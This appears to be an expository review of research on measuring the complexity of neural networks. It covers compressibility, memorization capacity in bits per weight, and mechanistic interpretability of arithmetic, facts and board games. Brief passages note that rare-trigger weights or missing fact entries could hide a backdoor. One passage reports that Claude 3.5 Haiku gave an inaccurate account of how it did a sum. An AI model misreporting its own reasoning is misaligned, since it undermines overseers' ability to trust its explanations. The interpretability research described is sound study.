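
Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect λ to description length. A larger region of acceptable settings allows coarser rounding, so the number of bits needed per weight is roughly:

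b ≈ (λ / d) · log₂(1/ε)

If a model with a billion weights had a λ of 50 million, half a bit per weight would be enough to keep the loss within 0.001 of its original value.

They tested the relationship in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. At a series of points in training, they estimated λ and found the fewest rounding levels each model could use without its loss rising by 0.5. Over much of training, the relationship between the two quantities was almost exactly linear (R² of at least 0.98). This is good evidence that the estimates track how much precision a model needs, but weaker evidence for the formula, which predicts a straight line for the number of bits (the logarithm of the number of levels). Both quantities also tend to rise during training, so some of the agreement may reflect a common trend.

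The estimates are also too low to be the true values. They were only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. With λ at 500 and a tolerance of 0.001, the formula would allow a model to be described in about 5,000 bits, or 600 bytes, ignoring constants. Urdshals and colleagues call such values unrealistic and compare λ only between stages of the same model's training.

One cause may be the way researchers estimate λ. They sample random weights near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss, and average how much the loss rises. Ji and colleagues found that under standard settings, the sampling moves each weight by several times its typical size and changes the model's predictions. They therefore sampled only weights that preserve the predictions, and measured the curvature of the loss in all 144 attention heads and MLP layers of Pythia-1B at 154 points in training.

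For each component, they could then count the directions in which the loss rises steeply enough to matter. No natural gap separated these directions from the rest, and lowering the steepness threshold by a factor of 100 raised the count about fifteenfold. A network's number of effective parameters therefore depends on the threshold, just as κ(δ), the length of its shortest explanation, depends on how much error one tolerates.

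Ji and colleagues also compared these measurements with the effect of removing each component. On a task of closing nested brackets, removing components with a higher λ usually did more damage, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. A ranking of which components matter on one kind of input can therefore be a poor guide to which matter on another.

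Rare inputs are a particular problem because the loss, like expected error, is an average. If certain weights matter only for one rare trigger phrase, changing them barely raises the loss, so they would count as free to vary.

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes using these ideas to rewrite a network so that its explicit parameter count equals its effective one. The rewritten version would have no redundant weights, so it would give a better measure of the network's size, but we would still need to explain what the remaining parameters do.

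### Complexity during training

If description length reflects what a network has learned, it should fall when the network replaces memorized answers with a general rule. Researchers can look for this drop during "grokking", in which a network first learns its training examples perfectly but does badly on new ones, then suddenly does well on new ones after much more training.

DeMoss and colleagues studied small transformers learning arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours. There are 12,769 possible problems for each operation, and the networks trained on 20% or 30% of them. To remove noise from the weights θ, the researchers looked for simpler weights θ̂ that leave the loss L almost unchanged:

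r(ε) = min { K(θ̂) : |L(θ) − L(θ̂)| < ε }

Since K is uncomputable, they used an upper bound. They rounded the weights, replaced matrices with low-rank versions where that saved space, and compressed the result with bzip2. They used an automatic search to find the amount of rounding and the ranks that gave the smallest file within the permitted error.

This method compressed the networks 30 to 40 times better than bzip2 alone. In networks trained with regularization, which discourages complicated solutions, the compressed size rose while they memorized the training examples and fell as they generalized. Without regularization, the size stayed high and the networks never generalized. In the main results, compression could change the loss by as much as 1, which can cut the probability of the right answer to 37% of its original value, but the same rise and fall appeared with other limits.

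The method's compressor can still fail to detect a simple solution. Rounding without low-rank approximation produced files about twice as large, and the fall in complexity was not visible in some networks that had generalized. Even the smaller files were too large for theory to give a useful guarantee of the networks' accuracy on new problems, partly because the networks had so many weights and so few training examples.

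In language models, by contrast, Urdshals and colleagues found that the estimated λ rose smoothly through training in all but the smallest Pythia models. The two studies used different measures, but a steady rise would be expected if a model keeps learning new things from its text. A late fall in complexity on one arithmetic task therefore does not imply that a large model becomes simpler overall.

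### Algorithmic cores

Another way to identify learned structure is to train several networks on the same task and look for what they share. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three small transformers from different random seeds on sequences built from four symbols. At each step, the current symbol repeats with probability 0.75 and is otherwise followed by the next one in a fixed cycle. After training, the similarity between the networks' weights was close to zero.

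Schiffman then looked for directions in each network's 64-dimensional internal state that vary across inputs and affect the output. In each network, three such directions formed what he calls an algorithmic core. Accuracy stayed at 74.8%, about the best possible for this task, when only the core was kept, and fell to about 25%, or chance, when the core was removed. Different networks' cores were nearly perpendicular to each other, but they matched closely after a change of coordinates. The rule by which each core's state changed from one symbol to the next also closely matched the rule that generated the data.

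Comparing cores removes details that depend on the seed, which would be hard to do by comparing weights directly. But the core's small size is not very surprising, because the method can find at most four directions when there are only four possible outputs.

In a second experiment, networks learned addition on a clock with 53 hours. After they had generalized, Schiffman continued training them with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and the core grew from about 15 dimensions to 50. When he turned weight decay off shortly after the networks generalized, the core stayed compact.

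Weight decay penalizes the squares of the weights, so it favors many small contributions over one large one. A single contribution of 1 has a penalty of 1, while ten contributions of 0.1 have the same total effect and a combined penalty of 0.1. These networks add using rotations, and any of 26 rotation frequencies will work, so the penalty is lowest when the network uses all of them a little. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed stable, but more and more dimensions had to be removed to make the network fail.

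So regularization can make a network's internal state more complicated, even though it accompanied a fall in compressed size in DeMoss and colleagues' experiments. The two results are compatible because a state with many dimensions can still have a short description. In Schiffman's theory, for example, the strength of frequency k tends towards a value proportional to 1 − cos(2πk/53). If real networks followed this exactly, one short formula would describe all 26 rotations, though a researcher who did not know the formula might still have to identify each rotation separately.

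Schiffman also tested six language models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion). The models had to choose a singular or plural verb after phrases such as "The key to the cabinets". In each model, a single direction in a late layer controlled the choice. The score below is the probability that a plural subject gets a higher plural score than a singular one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is complete reversal.

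| Change to the internal state | Score across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81–0.93 |
| Keep only the shared direction | 0.92–1.00 |
| Remove it | 0.10–0.24 |
| Reverse it | 0.02–0.09 |

In one example, reversing the direction after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 51% to 1% and raised that of "are" from 6% to 75%. The models' readings along this direction also had correlations of 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families.

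The scores after removal are well below chance, which suggests that some information about number remains elsewhere. In these phrases, the nearer noun always has the opposite number from the subject, so the models may be making the verb agree with that noun instead. The direction also appears late, in layer 62 of 64 in Qwen2.5, so it shows where the model represents its decision but not how earlier layers identified the subject.

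A task with more steps, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", needed a larger core. Schiffman had to intervene at two places in the text, the repeated name and the final word. The smallest pair of cores that was both sufficient and necessary had 16 to 143 dimensions in total, depending on the model.

A small core for one narrow task, like a small circuit, does not show that the whole model is simple. At 16 bits per number, one direction in Qwen2.5's 5,120-dimensional state takes up about 10 kilobytes. A list of 100,000 such directions would take up as much space as the text of a thousand books, and nobody knows how many directions a full explanation of the model would need or how much they would overlap. Someone also has to choose a behaviour and a way to score it before the search starts, and Schiffman says doing this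 systematically for models with many abilities is still an open problem.

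## Memorized facts as an incompressible part of language models

A single direction can control whether a model writes "is" or "are" because one rule covers every sentence. The founding years of universities follow no rule, so a model has to store each one separately, as it does Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons. They estimated that such knowledge would fill anywhere from a few books to tens of thousands, but experiments with invented facts have since measured how much a network can hold.

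### The cost of an arbitrary fact

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) calculates how many bits are needed to specify the year a university was founded. If all we know is that the year lies between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, and picking one takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. Background knowledge can lower this, since more universities date from the twentieth century than from the sixteenth. In general, an answer that has probability p given everything else the model has learned takes log₂(1/p) bits. A code could shorten one university's entry only by making other entries longer, so no code does better when averaged over many independent facts.

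Facts that follow from other facts take almost no extra information to store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented people, each with a pronoun (2 possibilities), birth date (67,200), birth city (200), university (300), major (100), employer (263) and working city. The base-2 logarithms of these numbers add up to 47.6 bits per person, a figure that *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) also gives. This is about six bytes. The working city adds nothing to each person's total because it is always the employer's headquarters, so one list of 263 headquarters covers everybody. The largest set has 20 million people, and a network that recalls all of it must contain at least 119 MB of information, however it stores the facts.

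### MLP layers as key-value stores

An MLP layer can act as a store of this kind. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) writes the layer's output as a sum over its neurons:

output = Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the token's vector and σ is the nonlinear function. The key kᵢ consists of neuron i's incoming weights, which determine what the neuron responds to, and the value vᵢ is the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is strongly connected to a feature for "in San Francisco", so activating the first recalls the second.

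Giving each fact its own neuron would make the network easy to read but would be very wasteful. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, a neuron has 8,192 weights, so a neuron that stored only one founding year would hold about a thousandth of a bit per weight. Trained networks store far more per weight, so many facts must share the same neurons.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, show how sharing can work. In the simplest version, a single matrix stores every pair of key and value added together. Looking up key kᵢ then returns:

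vᵢ (kᵢ · kᵢ) + Σ vⱼ (kⱼ · kᵢ), summed over all other facts j

The first term is the right answer and the second is interference from the other facts, which stays small if the keys are nearly perpendicular. The team built an MLP on this principle by first passing the keys through random nonlinear features. With F facts, m neurons and vectors of d numbers, the interference is roughly proportional to √(F log F / md) if the keys and values point evenly in all directions. Choosing among F answers takes log₂ F bits per fact, so the total information is proportional to F log F, and the number of weights is proportional to md. The stored information can therefore grow in proportion to the number of weights without increasing the interference. No design can make it grow faster if each weight holds a fixed number of bits.

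It is less clear where networks store facts than how much they can store. Allen-Zhu and Li removed the MLP layers from some models, which still stored nearly as much per weight after enough training, so models can store facts outside those layers. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) question the thesis that models recall facts from MLP weights as from a key-value memory.

### Measurements of bits per weight

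Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many sizes from scratch on their invented biographies, usually varying the sentences that stated each fact. They used each model's accuracy to calculate a lower bound on the information it contained. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, this bound was about 2 bits per weight, almost regardless of the models' depth, width or architecture. After 100 exposures, it was about 1 bit per weight for GPT-2 models. The models could use the facts to answer questions, so they had not merely stored the sentences word for word.

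Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on sequences of random tokens, in which there is nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. They measured how many fewer bits it took to encode each sequence with the trained model's help, and added up the differences. As the data set grew, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits stored nothing.

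On ordinary text, a model can also predict a passage because it has learned general patterns. A model that completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" correctly may have memorized the answer or calculated it. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues compared each model with a larger reference model trained on much more text:

memorization of x = (length of x using the reference) − (length of x using whichever model predicts it better)

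Information counts as memorized only if a reference model cannot predict it. As the training text grew beyond what the models could store, they memorized less about individual passages and learned more about general patterns. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens could store only about 0.002 bits per token.

The two figures measure different things, because one is based on repeating a random sequence and the other on answering questions about a person. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives a lower estimate of at least 2.00 bits per weight for one model. It measured LoRA adapters, the small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model.

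At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights can hold 14 billion bits of facts. That is 1.75 GB, or the text of about 1,750 long books. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate, without measuring it, that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

A readable version of the facts would be much longer than 1.75 GB, which is their size in an efficient code. An entry such as "Anya Briar Forger, 2 Oct 1996, Princeton NJ, MIT, Communications, Meta Platforms" takes 80 bytes as text and six in the code. If we ignore the information in the names, 1.75 GB would cover about 294 million people. Their readable entries would fill 23.5 GB, which is more than the 14 GB weight file.

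These figures are limits, and real models may hold much less. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20 when seven eighths of the training text was junk. Compression also suggests that some models hold less than the limit. PrismML compressed a model to 1.76 bits per weight. If the original had held 2 bits of facts per weight, compression would have lost some of them. So either the original held less, or the compressed model lost rare facts that PrismML's benchmarks did not test.

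### Rare facts and model size

Li, who is not the Li of the biography experiments, tested real models' knowledge with 1,400 questions, such as when a museum opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on, grouped into seven tiers of obscurity. Li removed 89 questions, mostly because they had ambiguous names, and gave the rest to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and the logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. For models that use only a few of their "expert" subnetworks for each token, the total number of weights predicted scores better than the number in use, as one would expect if the facts are spread over all the experts.

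Li then compared models of the same size released at different times between September 2023 and June 2026. Newer models' scores on obscure facts rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. Their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Developers had learned to fit more reasoning ability into the same number of weights, but not detectably more knowledge of obscure facts.

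We would expect this if facts are incompressible, but the evidence has weaknesses. Li sorted questions into tiers by whether increasingly capable "landmark" models could answer them, and dropped about 15% because a less capable landmark did better than a more capable one. This selection must account for some of the correlation with size. Models that often decline to answer also score lower than their knowledge warrants.

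The flat trend over time may partly reflect limited exposure to the facts rather than limited capacity to store them. For entities with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models correctly answered 73% of questions about names but 47% of questions about founding years. Li's explanation is that most texts about a famous bridge mention its name but not the year it opened. The test cannot distinguish a model that has run out of capacity from one that rarely saw the answers.

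### Narrow transformers with long embedding tables

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, report a result that seems to contradict these limits. They generated random facts with the same form as (Paris, capital of, France) and searched for the narrowest single-layer transformer that could recall all of them. The width d is the number of entries in each token's vector. When the number of facts N rose from 45 to 49,920, the necessary width rose only from about 3 to 19:

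d ≈ 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

A network of width 19 has 4,617 weights in its attention and MLP layers. Each of the 49,920 facts has 16,640 possible answers, so it takes 14 bits to store, and all of them together take about 700,000 bits. That is 152 bits per weight, far more than a 32-bit number can hold.

Most of the information is in the embedding table, which gives each token its starting vector and is counted separately by Basareh and colleagues. Every entity in these experiments has its own token, so the table grows in proportion to the number of entities. For the largest data set, it has 16,643 rows of 19 numbers and makes up 99% of all the weights. Each entity's three facts are worth 42 bits, or 2.2 bits for each number in its row. Counting every weight, the team measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight on the six largest data sets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

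Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, explain how the rest of the network can be so small. In their experiments, an entity's embedding is approximately a sum of vectors for its attributes, such as its birthplace and occupation, and the MLP selects the one needed to answer the question. When they froze a trained MLP and gave it suitably structured embeddings for a new set of facts, it still answered correctly, so it had learned how to select an answer rather than memorizing the answers.

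If the table cannot grow, the other layers must grow to store more facts. Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but varied the number of entities. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 144 entities and 64 relations, the model needed a width of 46. These widths work out to about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per weight, so the total hardly changes when the other layers store the facts instead of the table.

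A large language model is closer to the second case, because its vocabulary does not grow with the number of people it knows about. Most full names consist of several tokens, such as "Michael" followed by "Jordan", so no single row can hold all the facts about the person. Basareh and colleagues did not test whether the logarithmic growth continues when the table has a fixed size. They suggest that language models may have substantially more capacity than previously estimated, but their count of bits does not support this.

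*On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that about √N weights are enough to memorize N labels, ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming well-separated inputs. A million yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so a thousand weights would need about a thousand bits each to store them.

Regularities among facts reduce the space a network needs to store them. Basareh and colleagues' networks needed less width when relations were symmetric, so that "A is a sibling of B" implied "B is a sibling of A", or when one relation followed from two others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". The incompressible part of a model's knowledge is therefore smaller than a list of every true sentence it can produce.

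### A long table and a hard lookup

Memorized facts may make a complete explanation of a model too long to read, but the explanation could still be easy to understand, like a telephone directory. A person who knows that each line gives a name and a number can look up, check or correct any entry. An explanation of a model's factual knowledge could likewise consist of a page describing the format and a very long appendix listing the facts. This layered arrangement should work particularly well here because independent facts do not interact, so changing one university's founding year has no effect on another's.

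A trained network does not store its facts in a format as convenient as a table. In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to work out how Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. A table of the sports alone would take about 300 bytes, and a printed list with names would fill about 15 pages. But such a list is faithful only to the model's behaviour, and the team wanted to know how the weights perform the lookup.

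Early attention heads in the model combine an athlete's first and last names. Five MLP layers, each with about 10,000 neurons, then turn the combination into a vector from which a simple linear formula can extract the athlete's sport. A version of the model reduced to these parts gave the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

The team then tested two explanations of what happens inside the five layers, and neither fit the evidence. The first was that single neurons detected a pair of names and wrote the sport directly, but the neurons that wrote the sport depended on earlier ones that had already begun to combine the names. The second was that the first layers turned each name into an arbitrary code and later layers looked up the code. The sport should then have been unreadable partway through, but it became steadily easier to read from layer to layer.

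After six or seven person-months, the team essentially gave up. Small networks they trained to memorize random labels were no easier to interpret. They explained that nothing in training favors a readable arrangement when the facts share almost no structure. A few heuristics help, since some surnames belong to only one famous athlete, but most of the task is memorization. They recommended treating these layers as a black box and studying how later layers use the results. They did not rule out someone else succeeding, and they acknowledged that 1,500 facts were few for some 50,000 neurons.

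For many purposes, the list is enough. We can use it to see which sport the model associates with each athlete and whether the model is right. But we can't use it to predict what the model will do with a name that is not on the list, or whether editing one entry will disturb others. The list may also be incomplete, and a missing entry could be a backdoor. The team noted that without understanding the mechanism, it may be hard to verify that one has found every fact the layers supply.

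Later research suggests that recall has several parts. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to favour the right answer. An account of only one mechanism would be incomplete.

A lookup can have a short explanation even if its individual neurons are unreadable. In the MLP that Garcia and colleagues constructed, every neuron contributes to many facts, but a short formula produces all the weights from the list of facts, their vectors and some random numbers. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any MLP can be rewritten as a similar memory. This rewriting does not explain a trained layer, because it takes the layer's own outputs as its stored values, and the same algebra works for a layer that stores no facts.

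### Moving facts out of the weights

Some researchers avoid the problem by keeping facts out of the weights from the start. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) marks facts in the training text and copies them to a database. During training, the model learns to look them up, and the loss excludes the values that the database returns, so training does little to make the model memorize them. Ordinary retrieval systems, by contrast, give a model documents to consult but leave its memorized facts in the weights.

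*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends this to facts that do not fit a fixed format. When the model produces a special token, software uses the model's internal vector at that point to search the store, then inserts the best-matching piece of text. The store has about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, or 2.2 billion with web text added, and each is readable, editable and linked to its source. With the store, a model of 360 million weights predicted text better than a model of the same size trained on 40 times as much data. On a test of short factual questions, it scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. *KARLA* (2026) applies a similar idea to users' existing databases, and cites the limit of 2 bits per weight as a reason to store facts elsewhere.

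An external store makes most of the system readable to people, but it does not shorten the description of the whole system. Even at ten bytes per entry, the store's 2.2 billion entries would take up 22 GB, while the model's weights take up 0.72 GB at 16 bits each.

The smaller part still needs explaining, and it may also contain facts, including any that the automatic marking missed. At 2 bits per weight, it has room for 90 MB of facts. The search also relies on vectors that people cannot read, so a person can see which entry the model retrieved but not why. So far, Feldman and colleagues have tested the method only on models with 135 million and 360 million weights.

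## Compact algorithms or large collections of heuristics

A model that looks up facts in a database still has to do arithmetic itself. Sums all follow a single rule, unlike facts such as founding years, so a network that can add might have a very short explanation. It may follow a compact algorithm, or it may combine many heuristics, which are simple local rules that are right on some inputs and each raise the score of certain answers.

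### Addition as rotation

The best evidence for compact algorithms comes from small transformers that learn addition on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 weights adds on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, where 5 + 9 = 2, the same method works like this:

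1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30° per hour. Then 5 becomes 150° and 9 becomes 270°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are (−0.87, 0.5) for 5 and (0, −1) for 9.
2. Find the cosine and sine of the combined angle with two identities from trigonometry: cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The results are 0.5 and 0.87, which belong to 60°, the position of 2 o'clock.
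3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its own angle and the combined one. The right answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

The answers next to the right one score nearly as high, so the network repeats the calculation at other rotation speeds and adds the scores. At 150° per hour, the right answer, 2, again scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, score −0.87. Adding the scores from the two speeds increases the right answer's lead over the best wrong one from 0.13 to 1.

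The network trained to add on a 113-hour clock used five frequencies, and a sum of five cosine waves, one per frequency, accounts for 95% of the variance in its 1.4 million output scores. Removing any one of the five made the network's predictions worse. Most of what the formula leaves out seems to be noise that slightly harms them, because removing everything except the five frequencies cut the network's already tiny loss by 70%.

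This explanation fits on a page. The program "add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113" is even shorter, but it matches only the network's behaviour, not its intermediate steps.

Other networks learn a variant called the "pizza", which averages the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both variants follow one template. Each neuron responds to a set of numbers that includes the answer, and the answer is the number the sets have in common. If neurons follow cosine waves, as most do in their experiments, the number of speeds a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size. Increasing the clock from 113 hours to 12,769 would roughly double the number of speeds, while the table of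 sums would grow from 12,769 entries to 163 million.

Nanda and colleagues caution that they studied a small network with one task and one circuit, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work. A language model learns arithmetic as a small part of predicting text, and training puts little pressure on it to learn such a compact algorithm.

### Subtraction in Llama3-8B

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. When they replaced all activations outside the circuit with their averages, the circuit retained 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer.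 About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those MLP layers were enough.

Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to properties of a single input, such as the first number being even.

Such weak rules can together single out one answer. Suppose a network is given 226 − 68. One neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules allow 158, 168 and 178, and of these only 158 satisfies the third. The correct answer therefore gets the most support, although none of the neurons performs the subtraction.

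An automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. Switching off all the neurons that matched one pattern lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on prompts that fit the pattern, and by less on other prompts. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than following a robust algorithm or memorizing every sum.

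A list of these heuristics could be fairly short. At 20 bytes per neuron, the labels for all four arithmetic operations would take up about 256 kilobytes, a quarter of a long book. But they would explain the neurons only loosely, because a neuron counted as a match if its strongest inputs overlapped with the pattern by more than 60%, which leaves room for many exceptions. The researchers also built and tested the circuit on prompts that the model answered correctly, so the 96% figure does not cover its mistakes. When they examined some mistakes separately, they found that plenty of heuristics applied but added slightly less to the right answer's score than usual, so the labels alone would not have predicted which arithmetic problems the model gets wrong.

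### The same neurons in words and code

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* found that three Llama-3 models use a compact set of shared neurons for "226 − 68", a word problem about 226 apples and a line of Python. A list of the models' heuristics would be several times longer if each format needed its own. For addition and subtraction in Llama-3-8B, about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough to recover nearly all of the performance, as long as the attention heads and earlier layers stayed intact.

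The paper also looked at problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. The paper takes this as evidence that the failures come from a shared circuit in the wrong state, not from a separate circuit. But the copied neurons carry the answer that the successful run has already computed, so the result is stronger evidence of where the answer appears in both formats than of what went wrong.

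Neurons shared across formats shorten a description only if their roles also stay the same. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same families of heuristics in all three formats, although the overlap between families was much higher. A careful list of their roles would therefore have to note many differences between formats.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has a more organized method for two-digit sums. Researchers traced 36 + 59 through it in 2025 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the answer as near 92. The other uses a memorized table of one-digit sums to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a total ending in 5. Together they give 95. A reader can learn this method in a minute, although each path consists of many features that cover particular ranges or digits.

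The model also reuses the table outside arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 and 9 is active when the model predicts that volume 36 of a journal appeared in 1995, because the year before the first volume was 1959 and the prediction requires adding 36 to it. Such reuse saves space, but a complete explanation would also have to cover how the model detects that a citation calls for addition. The researchers left that as an open problem. The model's own explanation doesn't help, because when they asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

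### Board patterns in Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, a player places a piece to trap a straight or diagonal line of the opponent's pieces between it and another of the player's own, then flips the trapped pieces. Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves in random games. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but researchers can read the state of each square from its activations with linear formulas, and changing those activations changes which moves it predicts.

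In 2024, a team looked for the rules the network uses to compute the board from the list of moves and the legal moves from the board. For the first step, they found rules that apply to small parts of the board. One is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This is wrong in some positions, and later layers have to correct it. The rule covers only a few squares in one row, whereas a human player would use one rule for flipping pieces everywhere on the board.

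For the second step, 1,036 patterns of pieces make a move legal. The team found 610 neurons that each detect one or more of these patterns almost perfectly. In three layers, neurons tied to a single move detected 75.2% of the patterns this well. With a looser standard and no restriction to single moves, neurons covered 90.6%. Removing one such neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, so no single neuron determines whether a move is legal. The team's best guess was that the network uses a bag of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also contains a compact algorithm.

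### Turning transformers into programs

In these studies, people looked for patterns they could recognize, so they might have missed an unfamiliar kind of algorithm. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic method, which decompiles transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. One operation selects earlier positions, as an attention head does, another averages the information from those positions, and a third transforms the result at each position, as an MLP does.

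The method first translates the whole transformer into a program that computes the same outputs, provided that layer normalization, a rescaling step, can be replaced with a simpler linear one. The program has a separate variable for each path that information can take through the layers, so its length grows exponentially with the size of the network. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the program has 16,201,616 lines, far too many to read.

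The second step deletes every part that has little effect on the output and replaces the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations such as "find the same token". This reduced the four-layer model to three lines, which count how often each character has appeared, use the counts as scores, and output the highest-scoring character. A one-layer model for the same task began with 56 lines and also ended with three. The length of the exact translation therefore did not predict the length of the shortest adequate program.

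For a model that copies a string without repeated tokens, the program first records which token precedes each position. It then finds the position preceded by the current token and outputs the token there. Another program checks nested brackets by comparing the number of opening and closing brackets.

Huang and colleagues trained small models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a translation as successful if the program matched all the model's relevant predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

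| Type of task | Models generalize to longer inputs? | Tasks | Successful translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms such as copying and sorting | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithms such as copying and sorting | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages such as nested brackets | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages such as nested brackets | No | 3 | 0 |

This is strong evidence that small transformers often learn short programs when they generalize, but weaker evidence that models that don't generalize lack them. The researchers compared program and model on inputs of up to 150 tokens. A model that fails on long inputs makes many mistakes in that test, and the program had to reproduce them. A short program might still have described such a model well on the lengths it had learned.

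The method can also fail for technical reasons. It failed for brackets nested up to 3 deep, though it worked for 2, 4 and 12, because the simpler rescaling step did not work in that model. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be turned into a simple program, since its training text is so varied, but they think it may contain short programs for particular tasks.

### Two ways to sort a list

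A network with fewer working parts does not always have a shorter complete explanation. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers. All the models learned to sort random lists of this length, but their initial weights determined which algorithm each one learned.

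Some models used only the first attention layer, and removing the second had no effect on their accuracy. Their attention picked out a few numbers slightly larger than the current one, and the MLP layers selected one of them. In models that used both attention layers, the first handled numbers that were close together and could also give the second an upper limit, which narrowed the second layer's search for the next number.

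The simpler models failed on longer lists, while the two-stage models sorted them almost perfectly. Numbers drawn from a fixed range lie closer together in a longer list, and the simpler models had trouble telling close numbers apart. They also failed to sort a short list of consecutive numbers, a kind of list that almost never appears in random training data.

"It sorts the list" is therefore an almost complete explanation of the two-stage models' output. A complete explanation of the simpler models' output would also have to include which lists they get wrong and what they output instead, so these models compute a more complicated function even though their mechanism is simpler.

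The pattern did not hold for finding the smallest number in a list, where models that relied on one attention layer generalized better. For sorting, small changes to the scale of the initial weights could also determine whether models used both stages. When both layers started at a scale of 0.01, 26% of models did. Raising only the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased this to 100%, and raising only the first layer's to 0.012 reduced it to zero.

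### Long lists with short generators

A network that uses many heuristics may still have a short explanation, because a short rule can generate a long list of heuristics. For example, a few lines of code can print all 1,036 patterns that make a move legal in Othello. Each pattern starts at an empty square and runs in one of eight directions over one or more of the opponent's pieces to one of the player's own. On an 8 × 8 board, each horizontal or vertical direction gives 168 patterns and each diagonal direction gives 91, so the total is 4 × 168 + 4 × 91 = 1,036.

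Ordinary computer hardware has the same property. To add two 64-bit numbers quickly, a circuit can compute every carry at once. A carry reaches a given position if both numbers have a 1 at some earlier position and at least one of them has a 1 at every position in between. This one rule produces 2,080 separate checks, one for each pair of positions, so someone who examined the circuit one check at a time might call it a bag of heuristics.

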